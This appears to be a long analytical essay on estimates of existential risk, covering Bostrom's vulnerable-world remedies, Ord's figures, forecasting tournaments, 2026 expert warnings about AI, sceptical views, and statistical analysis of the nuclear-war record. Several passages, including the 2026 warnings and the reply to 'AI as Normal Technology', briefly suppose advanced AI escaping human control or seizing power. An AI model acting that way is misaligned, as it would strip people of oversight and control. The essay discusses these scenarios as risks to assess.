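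A policy analysis summarised in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) recommends nine layers of defence. It concludes that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker but mostly cannot stop a state, which other countries have to deter. Three independent layers that each stop 90 percent of attacks would together let through one in a thousand, but the protection is much weaker if an attacker who gets past one layer is likely to get past the rest.

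The order in which inventions arrive also matters. Bostrom's principle of "differential technological development" is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that protection comes first or soon afterwards. He admits that this does not solve the problem if destruction remains easier than defence even with the best possible technology. Nobody has shown that this is true of biology, and defences that work against unknown diseases are some reason to think it isn't.

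### Policing, global governance and their dangers

Bostrom looks for remedies that would work even if defence continued to lag behind attack. He rejects giving up technology, because permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He also doubts that making people less violent would help much. He estimates that halving the number of people with apocalyptic motives would cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent. Nobody knows whether devastating civilization with a new weapon would take one such person, a thousand or a million. Halving their number would make a difference only in the narrow range of cases where the full number would be enough but half would not.

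That leaves much stronger preventive policing and global governance. As an extreme example of policing, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. AI would analyse the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world GDP.

Policing at home would do little about a Type 2a vulnerability, where governments are the danger, and could make it worse by giving them more power to wage war. Bostrom thinks the world also needs institutions that can stop states from using a devastating technology. Some dangers would require both policing and such institutions. If one person could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would put everyone at risk.

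The main objection to these remedies is that they are dangerous themselves. Bostrom acknowledges that surveillance could help despots crush opposition and let a majority impose its beliefs on everyone else. A world government captured by a harmful ideology could make oppression permanent by never allowing anyone to try an alternative. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in the way Bostrom fears, and warns against relying too much on governance.

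Bostrom replies that a surveillance system would take years to build, but a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. He suggests building the capacity in advance without using most of it, and requiring several independent parties to agree before anyone could switch it on. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic. He concedes that even an unused system would make oppression easier, and he doesn't claim that the benefits outweigh the dangers overall.

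Whether policing lowers the total risk depends on how vulnerable the world is. Suppose that without policing, attackers would have a 1 percent chance of ending civilization each year, and that policing would stop 99 percent of attacks but carry a 5 percent chance per century of permanent tyranny. Policing would then cut the combined risk of destruction or tyranny from 63 percent a century to about 6 percent. But if only one in a hundred of those attacks were severe enough to end civilization, the risk without policing would be 1 percent a century, and policing would raise it to about 5 percent.

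## How high the risk is now

Whether Bostrom's drastic policing is worth its dangers depends on how high the risk already is. Published estimates run from about 1 percent by 2100 to near certainty. Nobody can calculate the risk from past frequencies, because humanity has never gone extinct, so it matters who made each estimate and how.

### Ord's one in six

Ord built his total from separate guesses about each danger over the hundred years after 2020. He gave one in ten to AI, one in thirty to engineered pandemics, one in thirty to dangers nobody has foreseen, and one in a thousand each to nuclear war and climate change. AI accounts for more than half of the total. He thought there was roughly an even chance that machines would outperform people at almost everything within the century, so his one in ten implies about a one in five chance of catastrophe if they do. He also assumed that people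 would respond seriously to the danger, and without that response he would have put the total at about one in three.

In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord reassessed four of these risks but declined to give new estimates. He had rounded his original estimates, usually to the nearest factor of ten, and none of the risks had changed by that much.

He thought climate risk had fallen, because the worst emissions path now looked unrealistic and climate scientists had narrowed the likely range of warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. He thought nuclear risk had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the approaching end of the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia, and a collapse in funding for work on arms reduction. On pandemics, he contrasted the development of Covid vaccines in one year with weak spending on preparation for the next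 outbreak. On AI, he welcomed the new interest from governments but worried about the race between the largest technology companies.

Ord also separates changes in the world from changes in what people know. Lower emissions made the climate less dangerous, while the narrower range of warming estimates showed that it had probably never been as dangerous as people feared. Only changes in the world are evidence that humanity is getting better at reducing risk.

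It isn't always clear what Ord's numbers cover. The forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* points out that his one in ten estimate for "unaligned" AI may or may not include deliberate misuse, or a gradual shift to a future that AI systems control. It also says the estimates could be wrong by orders of magnitude.

### Surveys and a forecasting tournament

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked participants at an Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks how likely humanity was to go extinct before 2100. The median answer was 19 percent. People who attend such a conference probably worry more than most, and Sandberg and Bostrom warned readers to treat the results cautiously. The answers are also out of date. The median estimate was 5 percent for extinction caused by molecular nanotechnology weapons and 5 percent for extinction caused by superintelligent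 AI, and few people in the field would now rate those two risks equally.

The Forecasting Research Institute made a more careful attempt in 2022 with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on questions about the near future. They made forecasts alone and then in teams over several months, with prizes for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy. The institute counted a fall in world population below 5,000 as extinction. These were the median forecasts for 2100:

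| | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| A tenth of humanity dies within five years | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The two groups' estimates differed much more for extinction than for the smaller catastrophe. Both groups thought something terrible could well happen, but the superforecasters thought it far less likely than the other group did that it would kill almost everyone. Months of argument hardly narrowed the difference.

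In a follow-up published in 2024, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. They discussed the subject for weeks and still disagreed. Their estimates were closer when they considered the next thousand years and a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, not just extinction. The worried group put the chance at 40 percent and the sceptics at 30 percent. Much of their dispute is therefore about when the danger will come.

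By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's short-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6 percent. AI won gold in July 2025. This weakens the case for trusting the superforecasters' low estimate of the risk from AI, but it doesn't show that the experts' higher estimate is right. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, and people who did better on the short-term questions were no more or less worried about extinction.

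### Warnings in 2026

Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI will kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, adds that Hubinger considered the current risk low and was describing a future without proper safeguards.

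Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives a much higher figure in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), which puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent. Irving expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome, though the deaths could come later. Irving doesn't claim the number is precise. It reflects a belief that the basic disputes about AI are still open and will stay open until it is too late to change course. That is a good reason not to wait for certainty, but uncertainty alone doesn't justify an estimate as high as 50 percent.

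Paul Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) quotes Christiano as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases Christiano as putting the chance of a disastrous end at 50 percent if developers press ahead as fast as they can. The estimate assumes that policy, whereas Christiano wants developers to pause.

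Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects other estimates of the risk from AI. The AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99 percent, Elon Musk at about 20 percent and Amodei at 10 to 25 percent. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of them mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10 to 20 percent, says that anyone giving such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

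Hubinger, Irving and Christiano are mainly describing a transition risk, the danger of building a particular kind of machine. Most of that danger would be over once people had either built it safely or decided never to build it. Turning these figures into a yearly rate and extending it forward would therefore be misleading, because it would treat the danger as a state risk. A state risk of 10 percent per decade would add up to 65 percent over a century.

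### The case that the danger is overstated

A sceptic can accept that AI, pathogens and nuclear weapons will cause disasters and still expect humanity to survive, because extinction is so hard to cause. If AI had a 30 percent chance of escaping human control this century, and one such escape in twenty killed everyone, the risk of extinction from AI would be only 1.5 percent. But this argument applies only to extinction. If AI kept control of the world for ever, the existential risk could be much closer to 30 percent even if people survived.

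The estimates are also open to attack because nearly all of them rest on judgement. A weather forecaster who gives a one-in-six chance of rain can check whether it rains on about one such day in six. Ord cannot check his estimate this way, and an estimate of 0.1 percent is no easier to check than one of 50 percent. A very low number needs justification too, although sceptics sometimes treat a lack of evidence as a reason for one.

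In April 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed version of the sceptical view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world, rather than to a separate species. In their account, after a method is invented, companies have to turn it into useful products, and then people and institutions have to reorganise their work around them. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Where mistakes are costly, as in medicine, caution and regulation slow adoption further. If AI spreads this slowly, people will have decades to notice its failures and correct them.

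Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) defended their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, and clarified that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They cautioned against treating disappointment with the newly released GPT-5 as support, because they do not claim that models will stop improving. They see little middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own development within a few years.

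The AI Futures Project, the group behind that scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The reply disputes six of its opponents' theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that progress has strict speed limits, and that people could contain the risk by controlling AI systems without giving them the right goals.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is most convincing about ordinary economic change and weaker against a loss of control inside an AI company. A hospital can take ten years to adopt a new system, but a developer can use its own model to build the next one the day the current model is ready. If that produced a system able to seize power, slow adoption elsewhere would not delay it. Their thesis therefore depends on the claim that no system could gain so much power so quickly, which Christiano and Irving doubt.

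Other sceptics question the motives behind the warnings. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls AI doom a story that the industry imposes. AI companies can benefit from making their products sound powerful. But commercial interest is a poor explanation for Coxon's and Irving's statements, because Coxon gave up a job at one of these companies and Irving is calling for a pause in development.

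Experts remain divided. In October 2025, three of the five experts in The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* said no. The mathematician Timothy Gowers once argued that AI couldn't want to kill anybody unless it had wants of its own. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) now counts that among the first arguments people think of, which have well-known replies. He has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, but still feels too uncertain to recommend a particular level of worry.

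### What a low estimate would mean

Even the superforecasters' 1 percent is high by the standards of human history. Spread evenly from 2022 to 2100, it comes to about 1.3 percent a century. That is about eleven times the likely upper limit on the risk of natural extinction that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues drew from the record of *Homo sapiens*, and more than a hundred times the limit they drew from the longer record of the genus *Homo*. The table shows what would happen if the yearly risk behind each estimate never changed, which none of the forecasters predicted.

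| Estimate | Time until half of such civilizations are gone | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford survey, 19% by 2100 | 300 years | 10% | 1 in 9 billion |
| Ord, one in six in 100 years | 380 years | 16% | 1 in 83 million |
| Tournament experts, 6% by 2100 | 870 years | 45% | 1 in 2,800 |
| Superforecasters, 1% by 2100 | 5,400 years | 88% | 28% |

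Superforecasters have little reason to worry about the next few generations. But if the risk stayed at 1.3 percent a century, humanity would have only about a one in 400,000 chance of lasting another 100,000 years, half the time *Homo sapiens* has already existed. The sceptics' figures make a lasting fall in risk less urgent, because people would have thousands of years to bring it about instead of a few hundred, but a very long future would still be very unlikely without one.

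### Gott's rule and the nuclear age

Gott's method, which Sagan criticised, estimates how much longer something will last using only the time it has already lasted, so it needs no judgements about particular dangers. Gott became known for applying it to the Berlin Wall, which he visited in 1969, when it was eight years old. He gave it an even chance of lasting between about 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years later.

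The nuclear age began in 1945 and is now 81 years old. Let r be the fraction of its total length that has already passed. The time left is then

future = 81 × (1 − r)/r

The nuclear age has lasted 81 years so far. If people today are at a random point in it, there is a 95 percent chance that r, the fraction of it already past, lies between 0.025 and 0.975. If r is 0.975, the nuclear age has 81/39, or about 2, years left. If r is 0.025, it has 81 × 39, or about 3,160, years left. The same reasoning gives a chance of 81/(81 + Y) that it lasts at least another Y years, which is 45 percent for a century and 7.5 percent for a thousand years.

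Under Gott's rule, the nuclear age has a 1 in 81 chance of ending this year, or about 1.2 percent, and the yearly chance falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of years since the age began. This is the borderline case in which risk keeps falling but nothing survives forever. The nuclear age could also end without catastrophe if governments abolished nuclear weapons or replaced them with something else, and Gott's rule gives no way to tell how much of the 1.2 percent comes from war.

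Critics of Gott's rule mainly object that people usually know more about a thing than its age. The rule gives a dog of any age an even chance of living to twice that age, and the physicist Carlton Caves offered to bet against it for a group of elderly dogs. Anyone who knows how long dogs live would take Caves's side. In Bayesian terms, the rule is correct for someone who starts with no idea of the time scale, and so thinks a total lifetime of 10 to 20 years is as likely as one of 1,000 to 2,000. People know far more than that about nuclear weapons, including who has them and how often something has nearly gone wrong.

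The answer from Gott's rule also depends on which period is measured. If the rule starts from the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, it gives humanity between about 5,000 and 7.8 million more years. Someone who thinks the nuclear age will end in extinction therefore gets two incompatible answers from the same method. People alive today also have little reason to think they are at a random point in the nuclear age, since they know they live soon after the bomb was invented. The rule is a useful warning against assuming that a recent arrangement will last for thousands of years, but it is very weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe.

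### The silence of the sky

Sotos and Cooper used the absence of visible aliens to support their gloomy forecasts. Hanson had made the general argument in the 1990s. No civilization has visibly spread through the galaxy in billions of years, so some step between lifeless matter and a galactic civilization, which Hanson called the Great Filter, must be very hard. Humanity has already passed that step if it is the origin of life or of intelligence, but probably hasn't if it is surviving one's own technology.

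In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Ord replied that the silence is much less surprising than it seems. People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying a series of factors, such as the share of planets on which life begins, with one best guess for each. This hides how uncertain the guesses are. In their toy example, there are 100 billion stars and nine factors, each with a best guess of one in ten. Multiplying these gives 100 civilizations, so an empty galaxy looks practically impossible. If each factor is instead equally likely to be anything from zero to one in five, the average is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy is about 21 percent.

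The real uncertainty is far greater, especially about how life begins, where reasonable estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the chance that humanity is alone in the galaxy at between 53 and 99.6 percent, after accounting for the fact that we have seen no sign of other civilizations. They concluded that this silence gives little reason for pessimism about human survival, because it is mostly evidence that life or intelligence is rare.

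The lack of any sign of other civilizations is weaker evidence that civilizations destroy themselves if they were already likely to be rare. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that civilizations usually destroy themselves and, independently, a 50 percent chance that they hardly ever arise. The silence rules out only the case in which civilizations are common and long-lived, which raises the probability that they usually destroy themselves from 50 to 67 percent. If there was already a 90 percent chance that they hardly ever arise, that probability rises only to 53 percent. Discovering independent life on another planet would make the silence more worrying, because the early steps toward a civilization would then look easier.

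### Simulating collapse and recovery

A civilization can also collapse and later recover. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated this for ten possible futures of human civilization over 1,000 years. Each year, a civilization's technology grows by a fixed amount and it uses some of its resources. It collapses if the resources run out or a random disaster strikes. After a collapse, it loses part of its technology, lies dormant for up to a century, and starts again with a fraction of its original resources. Blanco and colleagues ran each scenario 200 times, with small random changes to most of the inputs.

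| Scenario | Kind of world | Average collapses in 1,000 years | What causes them in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Age; Out of Eden | Abundant resources, power shared by all | 0 | Nothing can |
| Transhumanism | Post-biological, highly technological | None in about two-thirds of runs | Disasters, 0.05% a year |
| Deus Ex Machina | Aggressive technological expansion | 1.5 | Resources running out |
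| Ouroboros | Repeated collapse and regrowth | 2 | Resources running out |
| Sword of Damocles | Advanced but very risky technology | 4.5 | Disasters, 0.5% a year |
| Living with the Land | Low-impact society, scarce resources | 6.6 | Resources running out |
| Restoration | Rebuilding after an earlier collapse | 7.5 | Mostly resources |
| Big Brother is Watching | Authoritarian, scarce resources | about 10 | Both |

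The tenth scenario, a deregulated and fragmented "Wild West", also collapsed in every run. The share of time that a civilization was active ranged from 38 percent in Living with the Land to 100 percent in two other scenarios.

How fast a civilization uses up resources and what fraction it recovers after a collapse made the most difference in every scenario except Sword of Damocles, where disasters drive the collapses. The amount of technology that survived a collapse hardly mattered. Small improvements near a threshold could have large effects, so Blanco and colleagues recommend preparing for recovery, for example by storing essential knowledge and seeds.

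Blanco and colleagues conclude that a civilization's fate is less a matter of luck than of design, but they designed the simulated civilizations themselves, choosing values to fit the stories rather than from observation. Golden Age and Out of Eden never collapse because the researchers set both their resource use and their disaster rate to zero. Deus Ex Machina starts with 900 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, so it should run out after about 692 years, and its first collapse comes after 689 on average. The researchers acknowledge that real technology can open up new resources. The simulations can show how the assumptions interact, but they provide no independent estimate of how long humanity will last.

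They also suggest that long dormant periods could help explain why we have detected no other civilizations, but the effect is too small to explain much. If a thousand civilizations in the galaxy were each active only 38 percent of the time, the lowest share in any scenario, about 380 would still be active at any moment.

The model leaves out the number that matters most for human survival, which is the share of collapses that are permanent. Every collapse in the model ends in recovery, so even the ten collapses of Big Brother is Watching never amount to an existential catastrophe. If 5 percent of collapses were permanent, that civilization would have about a 60 percent chance of surviving the thousand years, and Ouroboros, with two collapses, would have about a 90 percent chance. If half were permanent, the chances would be about 0.1 percent for Big Brother is Watching and 25 percent for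 Ouroboros.

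## What the years without nuclear war say about the yearly risk

Nuclear weapons are the only man-made danger with a long record of exposure. Rival states have been able to fight a nuclear war with each other since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb, four years after the United States. None has done so in the 77 years to 2026. That record is strong evidence against a very high yearly risk, but it does little to distinguish a moderate risk from a low one.

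### What 77 years can rule out

The table shows how likely 77 years without nuclear war would be at several constant yearly risks.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 77 years without one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 3.8% | 5% |
| 1% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 93% |

Statisticians would call 3.8 percent the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly risk. If the risk were any higher, this many years would pass without nuclear war less than one time in twenty. That is different from a 95 percent chance that the true risk is lower. The choice of starting date changes the bound only slightly. The engineer Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, starts the era of nuclear deterrence in 1955, which would raise the bound to 4.1 percent.

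Suppose someone in 1949 had thought yearly risks of 5, 1 and 0.1 percent equally likely. After 77 years without nuclear war, they should give those risks probabilities of about 1, 33 and 66 percent, which lowers their average estimate from 2 percent a year to about 0.5 percent. Most of that drop comes from nearly ruling out the 5 percent risk. The 0.1 percent risk is now only twice as likely as the 1 percent risk, and it would take about 330 years without nuclear war in total to make it twenty times as likely.

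After n years without an event, Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of one in the next year at 1/(n + 2). For 77 years without nuclear war, that is 1/79, or about 1.3 percent. The rule assumes that every yearly chance from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely at the start, which means even odds that the risk is above 50 percent a year, and hardly anyone believes that. Another standard starting assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.6 percent, about half as much, so the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption as well as on the record.

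These calculations treat the risk as constant, but it has surely varied. Hellman thinks the worst month of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis probably accounted for more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955. President Kennedy put the odds of war in that crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, the crisis added as much risk as 77 years at 0.5 to 0.9 percent a year. His adviser McGeorge Bundy put the odds at one in a hundred, which is equivalent to about 0.01 percent a year over the same period.

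The older part of the record may also be weak evidence about the risk from today's rivalries. India and Pakistan have both been openly nuclear-armed only since 1998. Their 28 years without a nuclear war give an upper bound of about 10 percent on the yearly risk of one between them.

A long peace can happen by luck even when the danger of war has not changed. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) simulated histories in which wars began at a constant rate, using the sizes of real wars from 1823 to 2003. Most of these histories contained a stretch at least as long and peaceful as the decades after 1940. In this model, a war as deadly as the Second World War has a 43 percent chance of happening in any century, so a 77-year period has about a 65 percent chance of passing without one.

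### Whether survivors can trust their own record

Because only survivors can look back, the nuclear record could be subject to the same observer selection effect as the record of natural extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked out how large the effect could be, mainly for natural disasters. Let P be the chance that a disaster happened during some past period, and Q the chance that humanity would survive it. Among worlds that still have people in them, the share with such a disaster in their past is

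PQ/(1 − P + PQ)

If the disaster had a 50 percent chance of happening and humanity had a 10 percent chance of surviving it, only one surviving world in eleven would have the disaster in its past. People who took that share as the true chance would underestimate the danger by a factor of 5.5. This distortion grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, and it disappears when survival is certain. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we can take no reassurance from history about events that would certainly wipe out humanity.

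The philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts the arithmetic but rejects that conclusion in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Survivors' records tend to show fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest. Long survival is also evidence that deadly disasters are rare, because a species that faced them often would probably have died out. Thomas shows that these two effects cancel out, so the observed frequency over a long record is a fair guide to the true one.

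Thomas illustrates this with an imaginary Martian who studies volcanic eruptions on Earth. She would exist whatever happened here, so she has no reason to adjust the eruption record for her own survival. A person on Earth who knows the same facts about eruptions should reach the same estimate. Thomas applies the argument to the bounds on natural extinction that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated, and finds that they need no correction. He expects some philosophers to dispute his assumptions about how people should reason from their own existence. But his argument seems stronger, because evidence doesn't normally become worthless when nobody could have observed the alternative.

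This dispute matters much less for nuclear war, because many people would probably survive one. If Q is the chance that anyone survives to write the history, it is close to 1 and the correction almost vanishes. A stricter approach sets Q to the share of people who would survive, because any given observer is less likely to exist after a deadlier war. The table uses this stricter Q in the formula from *Anthropic Shadow*, with P as the chance of at least one nuclear war in the 77 years.

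| Share of people who would survive a war | Chance that survivors see 77 quiet years, at 5% a year | The same, at 1% a year | Upper bound on the yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (no correction) | 2% | 46% | 3.8% |
| Half | 4% | 63% | 4.6% |
| One in ten | 16% | 90% | 6.6% |
| Nobody | 100% | 100% | None |

Even if a war would have killed half of humanity, the correction raises the bound by less than one percentage point. The record is therefore reasonable evidence about nuclear war in general, but much more doubtful evidence about a war that would kill everyone.

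### Estimates from near misses

A count of wars includes only whether each year had a nuclear war, not how close it came to one. Hellman compares the years to coin tosses that have all come up tails, with heads standing for nuclear war. If the coin sometimes teetered on its edge before falling, as in a near miss, we have reason to think heads is more likely than the run of tails alone suggests.

Engineers estimate the risk of a rare accident from how often the steps leading to it occur. Before July 2000 the supersonic airliner Concorde had never had a fatal crash. But its tyres failed at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than a tenth of the failures punctured a fuel tank. In the crash that year, a tyre burst, a tank ruptured, the fuel caught fire and the plane went down. The first two steps had already happened often enough for a careful analyst to see the danger.

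Hellman published a similar analysis of nuclear war in 2008, covering only wars that began with a crisis over Cuba. His Stanford course notes, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, explain the steps. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6 percent a year. One of the three led to a major crisis, so he put the yearly chance of a major crisis at 2 percent. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance that a major crisis would lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, which makes the yearly chance of nuclear use 0.2 to 1 percent. His final range for full-scale war was 0.02 to 0.5 percent a year, which implies that the first use of a weapon had a 10 to 50 percent chance of escalating that far.

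Hellman calls this range a lower bound because it leaves out every other route to war. That is correct only if his guesses about the Cuban route are not too high. Bundy's estimate would put the chance of nuclear use in a crisis at 1 percent instead of 10 to 50 percent. Hellman discounts it because Bundy did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. This is a good reason to think Bundy was too optimistic, but we can't tell from it by how much.

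In his later work, Hellman estimates the risk of a major nuclear war from all causes at around 1 percent a year, meaning between a third of a percent and 3 percent. He argues that 10 percent a year is too high, because the world would then have had only about a one in a thousand chance of getting through 66 years without one. He thinks 0.1 percent is too low, because a thousand years would include about fifteen crises like the one in 1962, and at least one of them would probably end in nuclear war.

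The argument against the higher figure is sound, but the argument against the lower one depends on how dangerous each crisis is. If each had a one in three chance of ending in war, Kennedy's lower estimate, fifteen crises would almost certainly produce a war. At Bundy's one in a hundred, the chance of war would be only 14 percent. Even if every such crisis had an even chance of ending in war, one crisis every 66 years would give a yearly risk of just under 0.8 percent. A yearly risk of 1 percent therefore requires some added risk from smaller crises and accidents.

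### A model of false alarms

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, studied one way that a war could start by mistake. American or Russian leaders might wrongly believe that the other side had launched its missiles, and fire their own missiles before they could be destroyed. The researchers drew a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that would have to combine for this to happen. For each kind of alarm, they multiplied the number of alarms a year by the chance of each further failure needed for a launch. They then added the results to get the total yearly risk.

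From 1977 to 1983, American warning systems produced between 43 and 255 minor alarms a year. In three of those seven years, officers held threat assessment conferences for two more serious alarms a year, and in the other four they held none. As far as the public record shows, no false alarm in the United States has reached the next stage, at which the president decides whether to launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of one comparable case in Russia, after the launch of a Norwegian research rocket in 1995.

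They ran the model 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain inputs. The average result was a 2 percent yearly chance of inadvertent war, the median was 0.9 percent, and the middle 90 percent of results ran from 0.02 to 7 percent. When they assumed that leaders would believe a false alarm only during a crisis, the average fell to 1 percent and the median to 0.3 percent.

Much of this risk comes from how the model estimates the chance of failures that have never happened. It uses the same starting assumption as Laplace's rule. For example, if leaders have faced one serious false alarm and did not launch, that assumption gives an average chance of one in three that they would launch the next time. If the researchers assume fewer past false alarms, the estimated risk falls by less than one would expect, because there are then fewer cases in which leaders did not launch, and the estimated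 chance of a launch per alarm rises. Barrett and colleagues warn that some of their inputs are probably too high, while the routes they left out make the total too low. They advise readers to rely more on the ranges than on any single result.

The model is more useful for comparing safety measures. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have more time to check an alarm, and the median risk would fall from 0.9 to 0.3 percent a year.

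Estimating the risk still takes guesswork even when a model covers more routes to war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, described 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and collected 60 historical incidents, including the Second World War. They chose not to give a probability because experts disagree about how close the incidents came to war, with some historians thinking many came very close and others thinking none did.

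The peaceful outcomes alone cannot settle that disagreement. If each of the other 59 incidents had a 5 percent chance of ending in nuclear war, the world had only about a 5 percent chance of getting through them all. At 1 percent each, the chance was 55 percent, and at 0.1 percent it was 94 percent. Like the count of years, the record of incidents is evidence against a high risk but does little to distinguish between lower ones. A list of incidents adds information only when we can use other evidence, such as archives or interviews, to judge how near each one came to war.

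### What experts and forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament on existential risk, also asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill at least 10 million people before 2045 (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*). The median answer was 5 percent among experts and 1 percent among superforecasters. A sample of the American public said 10 percent. Spread over about twenty years, these come to roughly 0.25 percent a year for the experts, 0.05 percent for the superforecasters and 0.5 percent for the public.

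The experts thought the risk could rise or fall. They gave China a 25 percent chance of invading Taiwan by 2030, and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk. They also thought that six practical measures, including a secure communications network for leaders in a crisis, would together halve the risk. *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025), a Harvard Kennedy School announcement of a seminar on a later article about such a survey, gives the same medians of 5 and 1 percent.

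Older surveys gave higher estimates. Williams and colleagues cite one from 2005 in which the median expert put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 20 percent. No attack came, but even if that estimate was right, there was an 80 percent chance of none, so this is only slight evidence that the experts overestimated the risk.

A median can hide enormous disagreement among forecasters. In March 2022, eight forecasters with excellent records estimated the chance of dying from a Russian nuclear weapon over London in the following month, and the highest estimate was about four million times the lowest, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Another group, in *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, put the chance that a full-scale nuclear war would begin in 2022 at 0.35 percent and thought the yearly risk during the Cold War had been similar.

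The table shows how well the estimates fit the record if each yearly chance had applied throughout the 77 years.

| Estimate | Event | Yearly chance | Chance of 77 years without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues, average | U.S.–Russian war after a false alarm | 2% | 21% |
| Hellman, later work | Major nuclear war | about 1% | 46% |
| *Russia-Ukraine Conflict* | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.35% | 76% |
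| Williams and colleagues, experts | At least 10 million deaths | 0.25% | 82% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | At least 10 million deaths | 0.05% | 96% |

The estimates cover different events, which accounts for some of the spread. But the highest is forty times the lowest, and 77 years without nuclear war are compatible with both. A yearly risk between 0.1 and 1 percent seems a sensible working range, though it depends on judgement about crises and false alarms as much as on that record.

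### From nuclear war to existential catastrophe

The yearly chance of nuclear war is much higher than the yearly chance that nuclear war ends civilization for good. In the 2008 Oxford survey, the median estimates were a 30 percent chance that nuclear wars would kill a million people by 2100, a 10 percent chance that they would kill a billion and a 1 percent chance that they would cause extinction. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war lower still, at one in a thousand over a century.

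A war could become an existential catastrophe only if its effects spread far beyond the countries that fought it. The main way this could happen is nuclear winter. Fires in bombed cities would produce huge amounts of soot, and some of it might rise into the stratosphere, where rain couldn't wash it out and it could block sunlight for years. Temperatures would drop, harvests would fail even in countries that weren't bombed, and famine could kill far more people than the explosions.

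Lili Xia and colleagues modelled this famine in *Nature Food* in 2022 and estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. These totals depend heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere and on how people respond. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from an India–Pakistan war and found that most of the soot would stay too low to cause a nuclear winter. Food reserves, continued trade and crops that tolerate cold could also save many lives.

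Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion people alive, and the disaster would be existential only if they never recovered. Barrett and colleagues say a large war could lead to worldwide collapse and even extinction, but there is no record of global collapses from which to estimate how often people recover.

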